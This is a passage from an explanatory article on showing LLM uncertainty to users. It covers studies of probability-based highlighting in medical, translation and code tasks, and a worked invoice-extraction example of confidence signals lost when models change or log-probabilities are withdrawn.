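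More detail can even increase trust in wrong answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people GPT-4o mini's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw each word shaded by its token probability, and could hover to see exact values and adjust a threshold.

| Measure | No uncertainty shown | Words shaded by probability |
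|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right answers | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy of participants' final answers | 65.7% | 64.8% |

Agreement rose by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, so accuracy didn't improve. Another group, who saw a confidence figure for each step of the argument, opened the linked sources on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty. The per-step figures came from the model's stated confidence, so the study can't separate the effect of the amount of detail from the effect of the kind of score.

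### Poor signals and signals people can't use

Highlights may fail to help because they mark the wrong words, or because people can't act on them even when they mark the right ones. The code experiment is good evidence for the first explanation, since the two kinds of highlight looked alike and covered the same amount of code, but only the edit-based ones seemed to help.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of the other problem. In the main experiment, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, a separate error detector, or other professionals' edits. The highlights based on human edits best predicted what translators who saw no highlights would change. Those translators were six times as likely to change text that these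 highlights would have marked as they were to change other text in Italian, and 2.6 times as likely in Dutch. For highlights based on the model's uncertainty, the ratios were 2.8 and 1.8.

Even the human-based highlights didn't make translators consistently faster, and translators generally didn't find the highlights useful. But when Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers, translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them. With only three translators per condition in each language, smaller benefits would have been hard to detect.

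The medical experiment could have failed because GPT-4o mini's probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were wrong, or because the questions were hard to check. One participant reported verifying answers carefully through web searches but still got only half of them right.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns doubtful passages into a ranked list of things to check, with an explanation of each doubt and a suggested action. In a test with 18 people, the tool made checking more efficient than a display of confidence cues did.

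Some useful cues don't need probabilities. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and suggests highlighting those inconsistencies. *HoT* (2025) tested 63 students and found that they checked answers faster when the supporting facts were highlighted.

Before paying for a better confidence score, a developer could highlight errors the team already knows about and see whether testers correct more of them. If they don't, a more accurate score won't help until the interface changes.

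### A document-extraction tool changes models

A hypothetical tool copies the supplier, date and total from invoices into a database, and sends a field to a person if any token in it has a probability below 0.7. In this example, the tool processes 1,000 fields with a calibrated chat model, and the probability of the least probable token in each field equals the probability that the field is right.

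Suppose the developer then moves to a newer post-trained model that makes the same errors, but with log-odds 2.5 times as large. A temperature of 2.5 would correct this distortion.

| Fields | Errors | Probability, first model | Probability, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 16 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 21 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

With the first model, the tool flags 100 fields, which contain 39 of the 75 errors. With the newer model, it flags 40, which contain 18 errors. The developer sees fewer flags and may conclude that the new model is better. Raising the threshold to 0.89 would restore the original flags, but the developer needs fields with known answers to find that value.

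*Alignment is not free* (2025) reports that a developer lost a confidence signal after moving to GPT-4.1 mini. The post attributes the loss to alignment training, but its author later called this explanation "more of a hunch". A reader pointed out that earlier OpenAI models had also gone through alignment training, and suggested that distillation might be the cause. An upgrade can therefore remove a useful signal, though the cause in this case is not established.

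Next, the developer of the invoice tool switches to a reasoning model that makes only 50 errors. Because each answer now comes after a reasoning trace, nearly every token has a probability close to 1. The table assumes that a person corrects every error they see.

| Model | Errors made | Fields flagged | Errors corrected | Errors left in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chat model | 75 | 100 | 39 | 36 |
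| Newer chat model | 75 | 40 | 18 | 57 |
| Reasoning model | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The reasoning model makes a third fewer errors than the first model, but more of its errors end up in the database. Users may also assume that someone has checked the unflagged fields. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that partly highlighted text carries this risk and recommends telling users that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness.

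Finally, the developer moves to an API that returns no log-probabilities. The software then flags either nothing or all 1,000 fields, depending on how it handles missing values. If the API instead rejects the request, the problem is obvious. *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* is a post by a developer who used log-probabilities to indicate confidence in answers based on retrieved documents. After switching from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, the developer had to stop requesting them and asked what else could provide a score.

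### The remaining choices

| Choice | Accuracy | Money and delay | Detail available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an older model | Probably more errors on difficult invoices | No immediate change, but another migration when the provider retires it | Each token |
| Turn reasoning off | Probably more errors on fields that need calculation | Cheaper and faster than reasoning | Each token, if the API returns log-probabilities |
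| Run an open-weight model | Depends on the model | Hardware or hosting, plus maintenance | Each token and the whole vocabulary |
| Compare repeated samples | Keeps the preferred model | Five to ten times the price, with little extra delay if requests run at once | Each field |
| Use an outside estimator | Keeps the preferred model | One pass through a small model, plus labelled examples | Each answer, or each field if scored separately |

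The first three choices keep log-probabilities available, but the developer would need to have an open-weight reasoning model answer directly or use another score.

Repeated sampling suits short fields like dates and totals, but three samples may not be enough. Suppose a model reads a total as 1,480 in 60% of samples and 1,980 in the other 40%. Three samples will all agree 28% of the time, which hides the uncertainty. Five will all agree 9% of the time, and ten less than 1%. With a model that answers directly, the probability of the second digit could reveal the same uncertainty in a single response.

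A cheaper alternative is to give the same invoice to a second model that answers directly and returns log-probabilities. The tool could flag fields where the two models disagree or the second is unsure. This method would miss mistakes that both models make confidently, and it would depend on the second model remaining available.

The developer should also keep the reviewers' corrections, which no provider can withdraw. The developer can use them to reset the threshold after a model change or to train a model that predicts which fields people will correct, similar to the one behind the edit-based highlights for code. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that such data leave out mistakes nobody noticed, so reviewers should also check some unflagged fields at random.

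### What outsiders can't rebuild

Repeated samples are much less useful for marking individual words in ordinary prose. One response may say "Sales fell 4% in March" and another "March brought a 4% drop in sales." Software can detect that the claims agree, but it can't match the sentences word by word. It can therefore mark a doubtful claim, but it can't show how likely the model was to write "fell" or what it might have written instead.

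Some APIs let customers supply the beginning of a reply, so a developer could sample the next word many times. But taking 20 samples at each word of a 300-word answer would require 6,000 requests. This would be far too slow for autocomplete, which has to respond while the user is typing.

Losing word-level scores may matter less for long answers. Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to mark doubtful text, and the participants marked whole sentences, passages and contradictions between sentences as well as single words. Several of the programmers in the code experiment suggested highlighting whole lines or blocks.

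A provider can build word-level confidence displays because it has every token's log-probability and the model's internal states. *SpanUQ* uses internal states to estimate uncertainty for spans of text. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports that detectors of unreliable answers worked best when they combined the internal states of several tokens. A provider could add warnings based on these methods to its own chat product, but companies that build on its API could not reproduce them.

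O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* proposes that providers offer a separate, more advanced API for developers who want more control and information. This would narrow the gap, though developers would still depend on the provider to keep the API running. Even with internal access, a provider's own highlights could leave some false claims unmarked, since *SpanUQ* acknowledges a blind spot for confident errors.
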